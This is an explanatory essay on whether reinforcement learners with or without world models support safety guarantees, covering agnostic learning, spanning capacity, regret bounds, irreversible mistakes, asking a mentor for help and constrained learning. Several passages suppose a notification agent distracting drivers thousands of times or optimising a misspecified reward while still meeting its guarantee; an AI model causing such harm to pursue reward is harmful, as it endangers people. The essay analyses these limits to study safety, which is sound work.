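# Learning With or Without a World Model: Which Better Supports Safety Guarantees When Other Agents Change?

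## What does it mean to learn without a world model, and what does "agnostic" add?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns how to act from the consequences of its own actions. It tries an action, observes what follows and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. In supervised learning, it would be given the right answers instead. Model-based methods use a world model, which predicts what the environment will do next given the history and the agent's action, and they choose actions by their predicted consequences. Model-free methods use no world model and learn directly from experience which actions tend to lead to high reward.

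Each approach has an advantage for people who want assurances about an agent. With a world model, an engineer can work out what the agent will do and check a plan before the agent carries it out. An agent without a world model avoids the errors that come from a wrong one. The two approaches are harder to compare when the environment contains other agents, human or artificial, who adapt. People also often confuse this comparison with a separate question, which is whether a guarantee about the agent holds only if the truth is among the hypotheses in the learner's class. The word "agnostic" concerns this second question, so an agent can lack a world model without being agnostic.

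### The learning loop in an everyday case

Suppose a phone assistant keeps a queue of non-urgent messages, such as news of a colleague's work anniversary. Every few hours, it either sends the first message in the queue or holds it back. LinkedIn has run a similar system, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes its parts in standard reinforcement learning terms.

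The state is the information used to make a decision, such as how many unseen notifications the app icon shows, how many messages the person received in the past day, and when they last visited the site. The action is to send or to hold. The reward is a visit to the site before the next decision. The policy is the rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each state. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that state $s'$ follows when the assistant takes action $a$ in state $s$. It reflects how the person responds and everything else going on in their life, and the assistant has no direct access to it.

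A single visit is not the goal, so the assistant adds up rewards over time into a return:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later visits count. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from there on. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. If the assistant had the best achievable action values, $Q^*$, it would only need to take the action with the higher one. These values satisfy the Bellman equation,

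$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right],$$

so the value of sending now is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting well from whatever state comes next.

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much weight the assistant gives to later effects. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem at Twitter in *Should I send this notification?*, with opened notifications as the reward. They point out that an assistant with $\gamma = 0$ always sends, because only a sent message can get a response, and the harms (a person learns to ignore the phone or switches notifications off) come later. Some designers accept this limitation. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes a clinical trial in which a contextual bandit, an algorithm that picks an intervention for the present context and ignores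 later effects, chooses app notifications for people with high blood pressure who eat too much salt.

Yuan and colleagues also assume that states have the Markov property, meaning that once the present state is known, earlier states add nothing to the prediction of the next one. A person who is still annoyed about a bad week in March violates this assumption unless the state records the annoyance. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) drops the assumption. Its policy assigns probabilities to actions given the whole history of actions, observations and rewards, and its environment assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward given that history and the latest action. The drawback is that a complete history never occurs twice, so the agent cannot simply average over repeats.

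### The same decision without a model and with one

LinkedIn's assistant is model-free. Its engineers collected a week of logs from a small share of users. During that week the old policy sometimes acted at random, because the logs of a policy that never sends at night hold no information about sending at night. Each record consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. For each record, the learning algorithm computes $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ from its current estimates and shifts $Q(s,a)$ towards the result. The engineers used a variant, the Double Deep Q-Network, in which one neural network picks the best next action and another scores it, because a single network doing both tends to overestimate the value of the action it picks. The finished assistant sends when sending has the higher estimated value. It predicts only one number per action, a discounted count of future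 visits, and not what the person will do next.

Facebook's learning platform Horizon handles notifications in much the same way. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Horizon compares the values of sending and dropping a notification, then sends it with probability $\sigma(Q(s,\text{send}) - Q(s,\text{drop}))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so equal values give a probability of one half. Engineers retrain the network daily on the data its own decisions generate.

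Twitter's engineers began with a model of the person, and a very simple one. Each person has a streak, which stands at +3 after they open three notifications in a row and drops to −1 as soon as they ignore one. The model takes the ordinary predicted chance $\hat p$ that the person opens a given message and multiplies it by a factor $f$, which depends on the streak and on which of six user types the person belongs to:

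$$P(\text{open}) = \min\big(f(\text{type}, \text{streak}) \cdot \hat p,\; 1\big).$$

An opened message moves the streak up, an ignored one moves it down, and a message held back leaves it unchanged. These rules and an assumption about which messages will turn up later make up the whole transition function. With it, the engineers could solve the Bellman equation in a few minutes on an ordinary machine, without sending any messages. The solution is a table that gives, for each user type and streak, the lowest predicted chance of opening at which a message is worth sending.

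Both systems beat the ones they replaced. In LinkedIn's one-week test, the new policy cut the number of notifications by 3.49% while visits rose by 0.30%. In Twitter's 33-day test, the best variant sent 5.79% fewer notifications, raised the share that people opened by 7.96%, and raised the number of daily users by 0.20%. These figures do not rank the two approaches, because each company measured against its own earlier system, with its own users and a different reward. An engineer can use Twitter's model to predict beforehand how five ignored messages in a row would affect the sixth, and a colleague can dispute that prediction, whereas LinkedIn's network gives only the values of sending and holding.

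The boundary is less clear than these two cases suggest. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define a model as reversible access to the environment's dynamics. This means the agent can query any state and action, in any order and any number of times, whereas a model-free agent must continue from the state its last action led to. Under this definition, a large store of past transitions that the agent keeps replaying resembles a model, and they acknowledge that the line is thin. They also reserve the term "model-based reinforcement learning" for methods that store a learned policy or value function for all states. For questions of safety, it is more useful to count any agent as model-based if it chooses actions by predicting their consequences in a world model.

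### What a guarantee consists of

Neither company's result is a guarantee, because a controlled test shows only what happened to certain users in certain weeks. A guarantee has a conclusion, a probability that the conclusion holds, and a set of assumptions, and it is no more credible than the least plausible of those assumptions.

Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which all three are easy to see. The learner starts with a class $\Pi$ of policies. After interacting with the environment it must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, return a policy $\hat\pi$ such that

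$$V^{\hat\pi} \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V^{\pi} - \varepsilon .$$

Suppose the class holds a hundred rules for the notification assistant, each of which sends a notification when the predicted chance of opening exceeds some threshold. Suppose also that the best of these rules brings seven visits a month and the best conceivable policy would bring ten. With $\varepsilon$ at half a visit and $\delta$ at 5%, the learner must return a rule that brings at least six and a half visits a month, with probability at least 95%. The guarantee doesn't require the learner to come close to ten.

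A guarantee is agnostic if it ensures that the learner does nearly as well as the best member of a given class, without assuming that the class contains the truth or an optimal policy. If every policy in the class is bad, the guarantee still holds but is nearly worthless. An agnostic learner can still depend entirely on the environment staying fixed. Li's learner, for example, doesn't assume that $\Pi$ contains an optimal policy, but every episode starts from the same distribution over states and follows the same transition function.

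The opposite of agnosticism is realizability, the assumption that the learner's class contains the true environment, value function or optimal policy. Li observes that taking the best policy for each model in a class yields a policy class of the same size, so if the model class contains the true model, the policy class contains an optimal policy. The converse does not hold, since "send only at lunchtime" might be the optimal policy for someone whose daily life no available model captures. Assuming that the class contains an optimal policy is therefore weaker than assuming that it contains the true model, and an agnostic guarantee needs neither assumption.

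For a Bayesian learner realizability takes the form of a grain of truth. Such a learner gives each candidate environment $\nu$ a prior weight $w(\nu)$ and predicts with the weighted average $\xi = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu$. There is a grain of truth if the true environment $\mu$ has positive weight, however small. Then, for any sequence of events that can follow the agent's actions,

$$\xi(\text{events}) \;\ge\; w(\mu)\,\mu(\text{events}).$$

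If $\mu$ starts with a weight of one in a thousand, the average always gives the observed history at least a thousandth of its true probability. Candidates that keep forecasting worse than $\mu$ lose weight relative to it with each observation, and the learner's forecasts converge to the true ones along the history that actually occurs. If $\mu$ starts with a weight of zero, its weight stays at zero whatever the learner observes, because updating multiplies the prior weight.

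Misspecification means that realizability fails because nothing in the learner's class is exactly right. Twitter's model is surely misspecified, since people do not come in six types and the effect of an ignored message presumably depends on what the message was about. The system still won its test, so a misspecified model can be useful. But the test doesn't show how much less accurate the model could have been and still won, and Li notes that in some settings even mild misspecification makes guarantees fail.

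### Two axes, four kinds of agent

What the agent represents and what its guarantee assumes can now vary separately. Each of the four combinations has at least one worked-out example.

| | The guarantee needs the truth in the class | The guarantee needs less |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Universal AI with Q-Induction | Agnostic policy learning |
| Model-based | Bayesian planning (AIXI) | Planning against a set of models |

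Li studies agnostic policy learning, and the hundred threshold rules are an example of it. The agent needs no model of the person, and its guarantee does not require any of the rules to be optimal.

Bayesian planning is the opposite case. Its ideal form is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which takes the action with the highest expected return under the mixture $\xi$. As a notification assistant, AIXI would consider every computable account of how the person behaves, give simpler accounts more weight, and plan against all of them at once. No computer can run it. By definition, AIXI does as well as possible on average over its own prior. Because this is true whatever the world is like, it doesn't show how well the assistant will do with a particular person. That requires the grain of truth, and even then the agent can forecast accurately along the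 path it takes without knowing what would happen on paths it never tries. Kim and Lee cite a theorem on this limit. When values range from 0 to 1, for any margin smaller than 0.25, no deterministic policy, including AIXI, is guaranteed to eventually come within that margin of the best achievable value in every environment of a broad class.

Kim and Lee's agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction, shows why the axes need separating. It has no model of the environment and predicts only its own returns, yet the proof that it becomes nearly optimal still requires a grain of truth, meaning that its hypothesis class must contain the true distribution of returns under its own policy. The assumption is now about returns instead of the environment.

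The last entry in the table is planning against a set of models. The planner uses a range, say 10% to 60%, for how much a third ignored message lowers the chance that the recipient opens the fourth, and picks the policy with the best worst case over that range. The modeller doesn't have to find the right number or even assign probabilities to the candidates, but the guarantee holds only if the range includes the true effect, so it would not apply if that effect were 80%.

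### Three ways for an environment to change

The notification assistant works among people who change, so its environment is nonstationary, meaning that it changes over time. These changes come in three kinds, and each makes a guarantee harder to keep in a different way.

Some drift doesn't depend on what the learner does. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a user who ignores every notification on weekdays and opens every one at weekends, whatever the assistant does. Drift this regular disappears once the state includes the time of the week. For a similar reason, LinkedIn's engineers included the time since the start of the week in the state of a small simulator they built to test their methods. A new job or a new baby is harder to handle because the time of the week doesn't predict it, and daily retraining like Horizon's can only follow such changes with a lag.

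Other change is a reaction to the learner. For example, a person who gets too many dull messages stops looking at them. Twitter's streak writes this reaction into the state, and if people responded to their streaks by a fixed rule, the environment would be stationary again, with a richer state. But reaction is hard to tell from drift. The weekend user ignores long runs of messages from Monday to Friday, so in the logs a run of ignored messages predicts more ignoring, even though sending fewer would change nothing. Twitter's logs could not separate the two, because the old policy had mostly sent everything and the logs omitted messages that were held back. The engineers therefore introduced $\kappa$, the fraction of the correlation that they took to be causal, and replaced the factor $f$ with $1 + \kappa(f-1)$. With $\kappa = 0$, the factor is 1, so there is no reaction to the learner and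 the best policy is again to send every time.

They tried three positive values of $\kappa$ on real users. Compared with the old system, the number of daily users rose slightly at $\kappa = 0.2$ and fell slightly at 0.4 and 0.6. The three groups also had different daily limits on notifications, so the experiment does not isolate $\kappa$ or show that about a fifth of the effect is real. A model-free assistant has the same problem because, although it never has to specify $\kappa$, it learns its value estimates from the same kind of confounded logs. Including random actions in the logs, as LinkedIn did, helps either approach.

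The remaining kind of change comes from other agents that are themselves learning. Suppose a second app on the same phone has its own assistant, which trains on the same person's attention. When the first assistant sends fewer messages, the second learns that sending more gets more attention, and the person no longer responds to the first as they did in its logs. Or the person works out what the assistant responds to and leaves messages unopened to get it to send fewer. In both cases, the way the person responds changes, partly because of the learner's own policy. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that ordinary model-free learning is retrospective, because it improves a policy using past data, and that applying it among other learners falsely assumes stationarity.

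Kim and Lee's history-based setting gets around this formally by treating a rival that learns as a fixed function from histories to probabilities. The rival's learning algorithm stays the same even as its behaviour changes, so the environment counts as stationary again. Meulemans and colleagues likewise stress that Bayesian forecasts converge even when the future differs from the past, provided that the class contains the truth (realizability). But the class must now include the rival's learning algorithm, and the rival may in turn be forecasting the agent. The difficulty is therefore realizability rather than change, and Meulemans and colleagues call satisfying this condition a central and non-trivial challenge.

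### Where current language-model agents fall

Today's most prominent agents are built on large language models and do not fit neatly into either row of the table. The models first learn to continue text, much of it written by people about people, and in doing so learn a good deal about how the world works. They are then trained with reinforcement learning. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes two common forms of it and classes both as model-free. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects people's judgements of the model's answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the reward comes from an automatic check of, for instance, mathematics or code.

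So the standard agent contains a predictor but does not usually plan with it. According to Meulemans and colleagues, the second stage typically uses the pretrained model only as a starting point for the policy. The network that could have predicted how a person will take a message instead decides whether to send it, and training adjusts the network using rewards for past behaviour.

Van Duijn and colleagues describe one exception, WebDreamer, an agent for using websites. A language model proposes several actions, simulates the outcome of each and scores the results. The agent then carries out the best action and plans again. WebDreamer is therefore model-based in the full sense, and it did better than agents that reacted without simulating. Its world model is itself a language model that its developers trained further on about 3.1 million examples of interaction with web pages, so much the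 same kind of network can belong in either row, depending on how the surrounding program uses it.

Language-model agents have no settled place on the other axis. Developers judge them mainly by tests, much as LinkedIn and Twitter judged their assistants, and tests don't come with the list of assumptions needed to classify an agent.

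## What can be guaranteed without a model of the environment?

Supervised learning has an agnostic guarantee that assumes very little about the world. Researchers have mostly proceeded by finding out how much of that guarantee still holds once the learner has to act.

Suppose the phone assistant only had to predict whether a person will open each message. It has $n$ past messages, all independent draws from one unknown distribution, and it knows which of them the person opened. It also has a class $\Pi$ of prediction rules. The error $L(\pi)$ of a rule is the probability that it gets a fresh message wrong. As Li states the objective, the learner must return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a rule $\hat\pi$ such that

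$$L(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \inf_{\pi\in\Pi} L(\pi) + \varepsilon .$$

The obvious method is to pick the rule with the fewest mistakes on the past messages. It works if every rule's error on the sample lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of its true error, since the winner can then look at most $\varepsilon/2$ better than it is and the best rule at most $\varepsilon/2$ worse. For a single rule, Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of a larger gap at no more than $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$. Adding up these chances over the whole class shows that

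$$n \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\Pi|}{\delta}$$

messages are enough. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a hundred rules need 1,659 messages and a million rules need 3,501. The class grows ten-thousandfold and the data only have to double.

This calculation fails for rules with a continuous threshold, because there are infinitely many thresholds. But most of them are indistinguishable on the sample. If the assistant sorts $n$ messages by their predicted chance of opening, a threshold can fall in only $n+1$ places. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) extends this idea to other classes of rules. It is the largest number $d$ of examples that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. For thresholds $d = 1$, since no threshold marks the less promising of two messages as opened and the more promising one as ignored. A class with VC dimension $d$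 can label $n \ge d$ examples in at most $(en/d)^d$ ways, which is far fewer than $2^n$ when $n$ is much larger than $d$. So a term of roughly $d \ln n$ replaces $\ln|\Pi|$ in the bound, and because it grows much more slowly than $n$, enough data will always bring the error within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If the VC dimension is infinite, the class can fit any labels on some samples of every size, so a good fit is no evidence about new messages. A finite VC dimension is therefore both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee.

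### What changes when the learner has to act

The guarantee in reinforcement learning has the same form as in the example of the hundred threshold rules, but it applies to values instead of errors. However, the learner can no longer test every candidate on every piece of data. A single message with a known outcome can be used to test all million prediction rules, but an episode in which the assistant sent the first message provides no evidence about a policy that would have held it.

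This loss can be very expensive. If an episode has $H$ steps with $A$ actions at each, and there are $|\mathcal X|$ states, then some policy classes require on the order of

$$\frac{\min\{A^H,\ |\Pi|,\ |\mathcal X|A\}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. Each term in the minimum corresponds to a crude method. The learner can act at random and score each policy on the episodes that happen to match its choices, which is a fraction $A^{-H}$ of them. It can try the policies one by one. Or it can study every state separately. With 30 decisions to send or hold, $A^H$ is already over a billion.

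One option is to assume that the environment is simple. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank MDPs and Rich Observations* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the transition matrix has rank at most $d$ under every policy in the class, which roughly means that $d$ hidden factors capture everything about the present that affects the future. The expected reward at each step is then a fixed linear combination of the expected rewards at the previous $d$ steps, so the learner can estimate the first $3d$ steps from random actions and extrapolate the rest. The amount of data needed becomes exponential in $d$ instead of $H$, and the paper proves that some exponential dependence on $d$ is unavoidable. But it's hard to see how anyone would establish the rank of an environment full of people.

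### Spanning capacity

Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, instead put the condition on the policy class $\Pi$, which the designer chooses and can inspect. The spanning capacity $\mathfrak C(\Pi)$ is the largest number of state-action pairs, each reached by at least one policy in $\Pi$, at any single time step in any deterministic environment.

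Suppose the assistant makes 30 decisions per episode and its class contains a million policies. Each policy sends in one particular state, such as "eighth decision, two unseen notifications, last visit yesterday", and holds every message in all other states. In a deterministic environment, always holding produces a single path through 30 states. Each policy in the class follows that path unless it reaches its special state, where it sends and then holds for the rest of the episode. The policies can therefore leave the path at any of 30 states or never leave it, so the spanning capacity is 31. If each policy may send in up to $\ell$ states, the capacity grows like $H^\ell$, where $H$ is the number of decisions per episode.

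A learner needs at least this many samples. Suppose only one of the $\mathfrak C(\Pi)$ reachable pairs gives a reward, and the learner doesn't know which. Each episode visits only one pair at that step, so the learner would have to search them all.

Whether that many samples are also enough depends on how the learner may interact with the environment. Suppose it has a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a sampled reward and next state. Jia and colleagues proved that it then needs at most about

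$$\frac{H\,\mathfrak C(\Pi)}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}$$

samples, which matches the lower bound up to a factor of $H\log|\Pi|$. The learner builds a tree of sampled outcomes that covers every pair some policy in the class could reach, and then reads off from this one tree how each policy would have fared. It repeats this with fresh trees and averages. In the example, a tree takes at most $30 \times 31 = 930$ queries. If the total reward per episode lies between 0 and 1, the Hoeffding calculation applies unchanged, so 3,501 trees, or about 3.3 million queries, are enough to evaluate all million policies to within 0.05. The simulator has brought back the situation of supervised learning, in which each piece of data tests the whole class.

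Requiring a simulator is a strong assumption, though. Moerland and colleagues defined a model as reversible access to the environment's dynamics, and this simulator meets that definition. The learner doesn't have to build a world model only because it is given one.

### Learning without a reset button

An assistant on a real phone cannot return to Monday morning and choose not to send a message it already sent. It learns in the ordinary online setting, where the learner picks a policy, runs an episode from the start and observes what happens. A small spanning capacity is still necessary in this setting, but Jia and colleagues showed that it is no longer sufficient.

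The counterexample uses combination locks. In each lock, the learner must take the right action at every one of $H$ steps, and one mistake moves it permanently to a bad chain of states. There are $2^{2H}$ locks, and each episode starts in one of them at random. Mistakes affect the reward in only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the locks, where the best policy earns a reward with probability 3/4 and a mistake lowers this to 1/2. In the other locks, every policy earns a reward with probability 1/2. The states don't show whether the learner is still on the good chain. With a simulator, it could return to the same lock and try something else, but online it will almost never meet the same lock twice. For a whole number $\ell$ between 2 and $H$, the construction gives a class with spanning capacity of at most about $H^{4\ell+2}$ that needs on the order of $\min\{\varepsilon^{-\ell},\,2^{H/3}\}$ episodes,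 which no polynomial in the spanning capacity can bound. The example depends on random transitions. If transitions are deterministic, the learner can get back to any earlier state by repeating its actions, and spanning capacity is enough again.

As with the locks, a learner does not meet the same person in the same circumstances twice. It helps if policies overlap, because an episode generated by one is then evidence about many others. The sunflower property makes this precise. A class of policies is a $(K,D)$-sunflower if there is a core of at most $K$ policies and each policy in the class has at most $D$ special states, called its petals. Any stretch of behaviour a policy in the class could produce must either be one that a core policy could also produce or pass through one of the policy's petals after the stretch's first state. In the example with a million policies, the core consists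 of the policy that always holds and, for each of the 30 steps, a policy that sends at that step in any state and holds otherwise. There are therefore 31 core policies, and each policy in the class has one petal.

An algorithm named POPLER exploits this structure. It runs random core policies and reweights the resulting data to estimate the value of every policy in the class at once. This goes wrong only on episodes that pass through petals. If a policy rarely reaches a petal, the error is small and POPLER ignores it; otherwise POPLER goes to that petal and explores onwards from there. It needs about

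$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{H D^6\, \mathfrak C(\Pi)}{\varepsilon^4}\right) K^2 \log\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}$$

episodes. The sunflower property isn't sufficient without a small spanning capacity either, and a single condition that is both necessary and sufficient for online learning remains to be found. For the policies with one exception, Jia and colleagues obtained a better bound of about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, or 2.7 million episodes at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ before constants and logarithms. A company with many users could collect that many, on the assumption that all of them are draws from one unchanging population. An assistant that learns about one person could not.

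### Why policy learning cannot exploit an easy environment

These bounds cover the worst environment for a given policy class. Most environments are easier, but Li proved that an agnostic policy learner cannot, in general, detect this and finish early, even with a simulator.

The proof uses another combination lock. The environment is simple, with only two hidden states at each step, good and bad. But the learner sees only observations. There are $2^{2H}$ of these per step, of which $2^H$ belong to the good state and the rest to the bad one. The policy class contains every fixed sequence of $H$ actions. Because nearly every observation is new, the learner can't tell whether it has already made a mistake, so it has to guess whole sequences, which takes a number of samples exponential in $H$. A simulator helps little, because at $H = 30$ only about one observation in a billion belongs to the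 good state and the learner doesn't know which ones to request.

A value-based learner can do better. Li cites a result for learners that have a class $\mathcal F$ of action-value functions containing the true $Q^*$ and a simulator that can return to states already visited. The number of samples they need is polynomial in $H$, $\log|\mathcal F|$ and a measure of how hard the environment is to cover, which equals 2 for this lock. Unlike a list of actions, which gives no information about which observations belong together, a value function assigns a number to each observation, and the Bellman equation relates that number to the ones that follow. Experience at one step can therefore rule out candidate functions at another.

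The advantage comes from realizability, the assumption that the function class contains $Q^*$. If nobody knows which observations are good, a class that is sure to contain $Q^*$ must allow for every way of dividing them up. This makes $\log|\mathcal F|$ exponential in $H$ and removes the advantage. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) studied whether better access to the environment helps instead. They considered letting the learner return to states it has visited, and letting it start from a distribution that covers the state space well. They found that agnostic policy learning stays intractable with only one of these, but becomes tractable with both in environments like this lock, where each observation belongs to one of a few hidden states.

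### Guarantees with no assumption about the rewards

Every result so far is agnostic about the policy class and assumes a fixed environment. A different line of theory drops that assumption too. At each of $T$ steps the learner chooses among $N$ options, and each option $i$ has a reward $r_t(i)$ between 0 and 1. The rewards can come from anywhere, including an opponent who knows the learner's algorithm. External regret is the shortfall against the best fixed option in hindsight:

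$$R_T \;=\; \max_i \sum_{t=1}^T r_t(i) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^T r_t(i_t),$$

where $i_t$ is the option the learner chose. An algorithm is "no-regret" if $R_T/T$ tends to zero whatever the rewards are.

Multiplicative weights is the standard example. Let $G_i$ be the total reward that option $i$ would have earned so far. The learner picks option $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\eta G_i}$, where $\eta$ controls how fast it shifts towards the leaders. To bound its regret, follow the sum of weights $W = \sum_i e^{\eta G_i}$. It starts at $N$ and ends no lower than $e^{\eta G_{\text{best}}}$, the weight of the best option. At each step $\ln W$ rises by at most $\eta$ times the learner's expected reward, plus $\eta^2/8$. Putting these facts together gives

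$$G_{\text{best}} - G_{\text{learner}} \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8} \;=\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,T\ln N} \quad\text{for}\quad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{8\ln N}{T}} .$$

With seven options and a million steps, the expected regret is at most 986, regardless of where the rewards come from.

This calculation assumes that the learner sees what every option would have earned. A learner that sees only the reward of the option it chose can use EXP3, which estimates the rewards by dividing the observed one by the probability of choosing that option and counting the others as zero. These estimates are right on average but noisier, and the bound rises to $\sqrt{2TN\ln N}$, about 5,200 in the same example.

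The guarantee is relative to the best fixed option, which may be poor, so it doesn't determine how much reward the learner gets. In *Can a Learner Regret Using a No–Regret Algorithm?*, Abdelraouf and Shamma (2026) compared a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights with three rules that lack its regret guarantee. When one option gave a steady reward of 0.5 and the other swung between −1 and 1, the three rules averaged 0.374, 0.453 and 0.467, all below the average for multiplicative weights. But when the two options swung in opposite directions, multiplicative weights averaged zero, as either option would have done alone, and the other rules did better by following the swings.

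External regret also takes the rewards as given. When other agents set those rewards, it doesn't account for how they would have reacted to a different choice. Policy regret, a separate measure, includes those reactions.

### A thousand accidents

Suppose the learner runs for a million steps with a regret of 1,000, which is about what multiplicative weights ensures with seven options. Suppose also that each accident reduces the reward by one unit, and that the best fixed option has no accidents and otherwise earns the same reward as the learner. The learner can then have a thousand accidents and still meet the guarantee. It can have even more if it earns more than the best option on other steps.

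Increasing the penalty for an accident doesn't help much. If each accident carries a penalty of 100 units and other rewards stay between 0 and 1, the range of rewards becomes about a hundred times as wide. The regret bound grows by the same factor, to roughly 100,000, so it still allows about a thousand accidents.

The bound is only an upper limit on these accidents, and a real learner may have far fewer. The permitted rate also falls over time. After a hundred million steps, the bound permits about 10,000 accidents in total, or one per 10,000 steps, down from one per 1,000. That is a decent guarantee when the accident is an unwelcome notification, but it is no guarantee against a harm that nobody will accept even once.

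The guarantee is even weaker if every rule in the comparison class causes harm. Suppose the harm is a notification that distracts someone who is driving. None of the hundred threshold rules for the assistant takes driving into account, so all of them cause this harm. If the best rule does so in 2% of a million decisions, an agnostic learner that matches it can distract drivers 20,000 times and still satisfy its guarantee.

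Finally, the reward may be wrong. A reward like LinkedIn's, which counts visits to the site, would count it as a success when a driver picks up the phone to visit. An agent could then have zero regret no matter how many accidents resulted, and a better learning algorithm would only learn the same behavior faster.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

In all these cases the learner can keep learning after an accident. Suppose instead that the first move is irreversible, and that there are two possible environments. In the first, pressing the left button leads to heaven, with a reward of 1 at every later step, and pressing the right button leads to hell, with a reward of 0 forever. In the second, the buttons are swapped. The agent discovers which environment it is in after one step, but by then it can no longer use the information. Over $T$ steps, an agent that presses left with probability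 $p$ loses on average about $(1-p)T$ in the first environment and $pT$ in the second, compared with the best policy for each. One of these losses is at least $T/2$, so over a million steps any agent has an expected loss of at least about half a million units of reward in one of the two environments.

The agent's external regret is at most 1, even though it ends up with the worst possible outcome. Once the agent is in hell, every action earns 0, so no fixed action would have done better on the rewards as they came, except perhaps on the first move. Theorems that compare the agent with the best policy from the start avoid this problem, usually by assuming that the agent can always get from any state to any other.

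More ambitious guarantees increase the danger. An asymptotically optimal agent must eventually act as well as possible in every environment of a broad class, so it can never stop checking whether some untried action would be better. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that if an agent is optimal in a strong sense and its environment cannot provide near-maximal rewards forever, then every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. The proof applies to agents with or without a world model, so adding a model does not remove the problem.

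In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) changed the objective to account for irreversible mistakes. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximize the product of the payoffs instead of their sum. A regret of 1,000 over a million steps is an average shortfall of one in a thousand per step, which leaves a chance of survival of about $0.999^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or less than one in $10^{400}$. Even a risk of one in a million per step leaves only a 37% chance of surviving a million steps.

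To do better, the learner needs outside help, in this case from a mentor it can ask what to do. Plaut and colleagues showed that in general a learner must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that would be learnable without any danger, their algorithm's regret and its rate of asking both go to zero as the time horizon grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that the agent acts on its own in states close to ones it has asked about, and asks in unfamiliar ones. The aim is for total regret to shrink towards zero as the horizon grows, whereas an ordinary no-regret algorithm lets the total rise. The result guarantees only that the agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does. It also requires a measure of distance under which nearby states are alike in what makes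 them dangerous.

### Constraints, and the knowledge they require

Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning would object that accidents don't belong in the reward. They give the agent a separate cost function. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) uses a version in which the cost is 1 in an unacceptable state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent looks for the highest return among policies whose expected total cost stays below a threshold $\beta$. The cost function is a simple safety specification, a precise statement of which outcomes count as unacceptable. It addresses the problem of trade-offs because no number of site visits can make up for distracting drivers beyond the threshold. It also corrects for the wrong reward, provided that someone has thought of the harm and the phone can detect it. If no policy in the class satisfies the constraint, the designer at least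 learns that the problem as posed has no solution.

A positive threshold still permits some accidents. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that if accidents must never happen, the threshold must be zero, since any other value is an arbitrary decision about acceptable risk. But some algorithms can learn only if they are allowed to violate the constraint during learning. The amount of violation they need, measured as total cost, ranges from around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks to well below 1 on tasks that limit a robot's speed.

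An agent that eventually learns to satisfy the constraint may still violate it during training. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish soft constraints, which shape the policy the agent eventually learns but don't restrict its exploratory actions, from hard constraints, which change unsafe actions before the agent takes them. The usual way to enforce a hard constraint is a safety filter, and its basic forms need a model of the system. For model-free deep reinforcement learning with soft constraints, *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* acknowledges that it is typically impossible to guarantee that the agent never uses a policy that violates the constraints during training.

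Theorists have nevertheless proved that a learner can avoid all violations during learning without a full model in advance, if it starts with the right knowledge. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires that some policy satisfy the constraints with room to spare, and that the learner know which policy it is. A learner that has to find such a policy by trial may violate the constraints while searching. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) shows why the learner needs this knowledge. A common strategy is to estimate rewards optimistically, so that the learner explores, and safety pessimistically, so that it runs only policies that are safe under the least favourable reading of the data. At the beginning there are hardly any data, and there may be no policy that passes the pessimistic test. The learner can then run a policy it already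 knows to be safe until the estimates improve.

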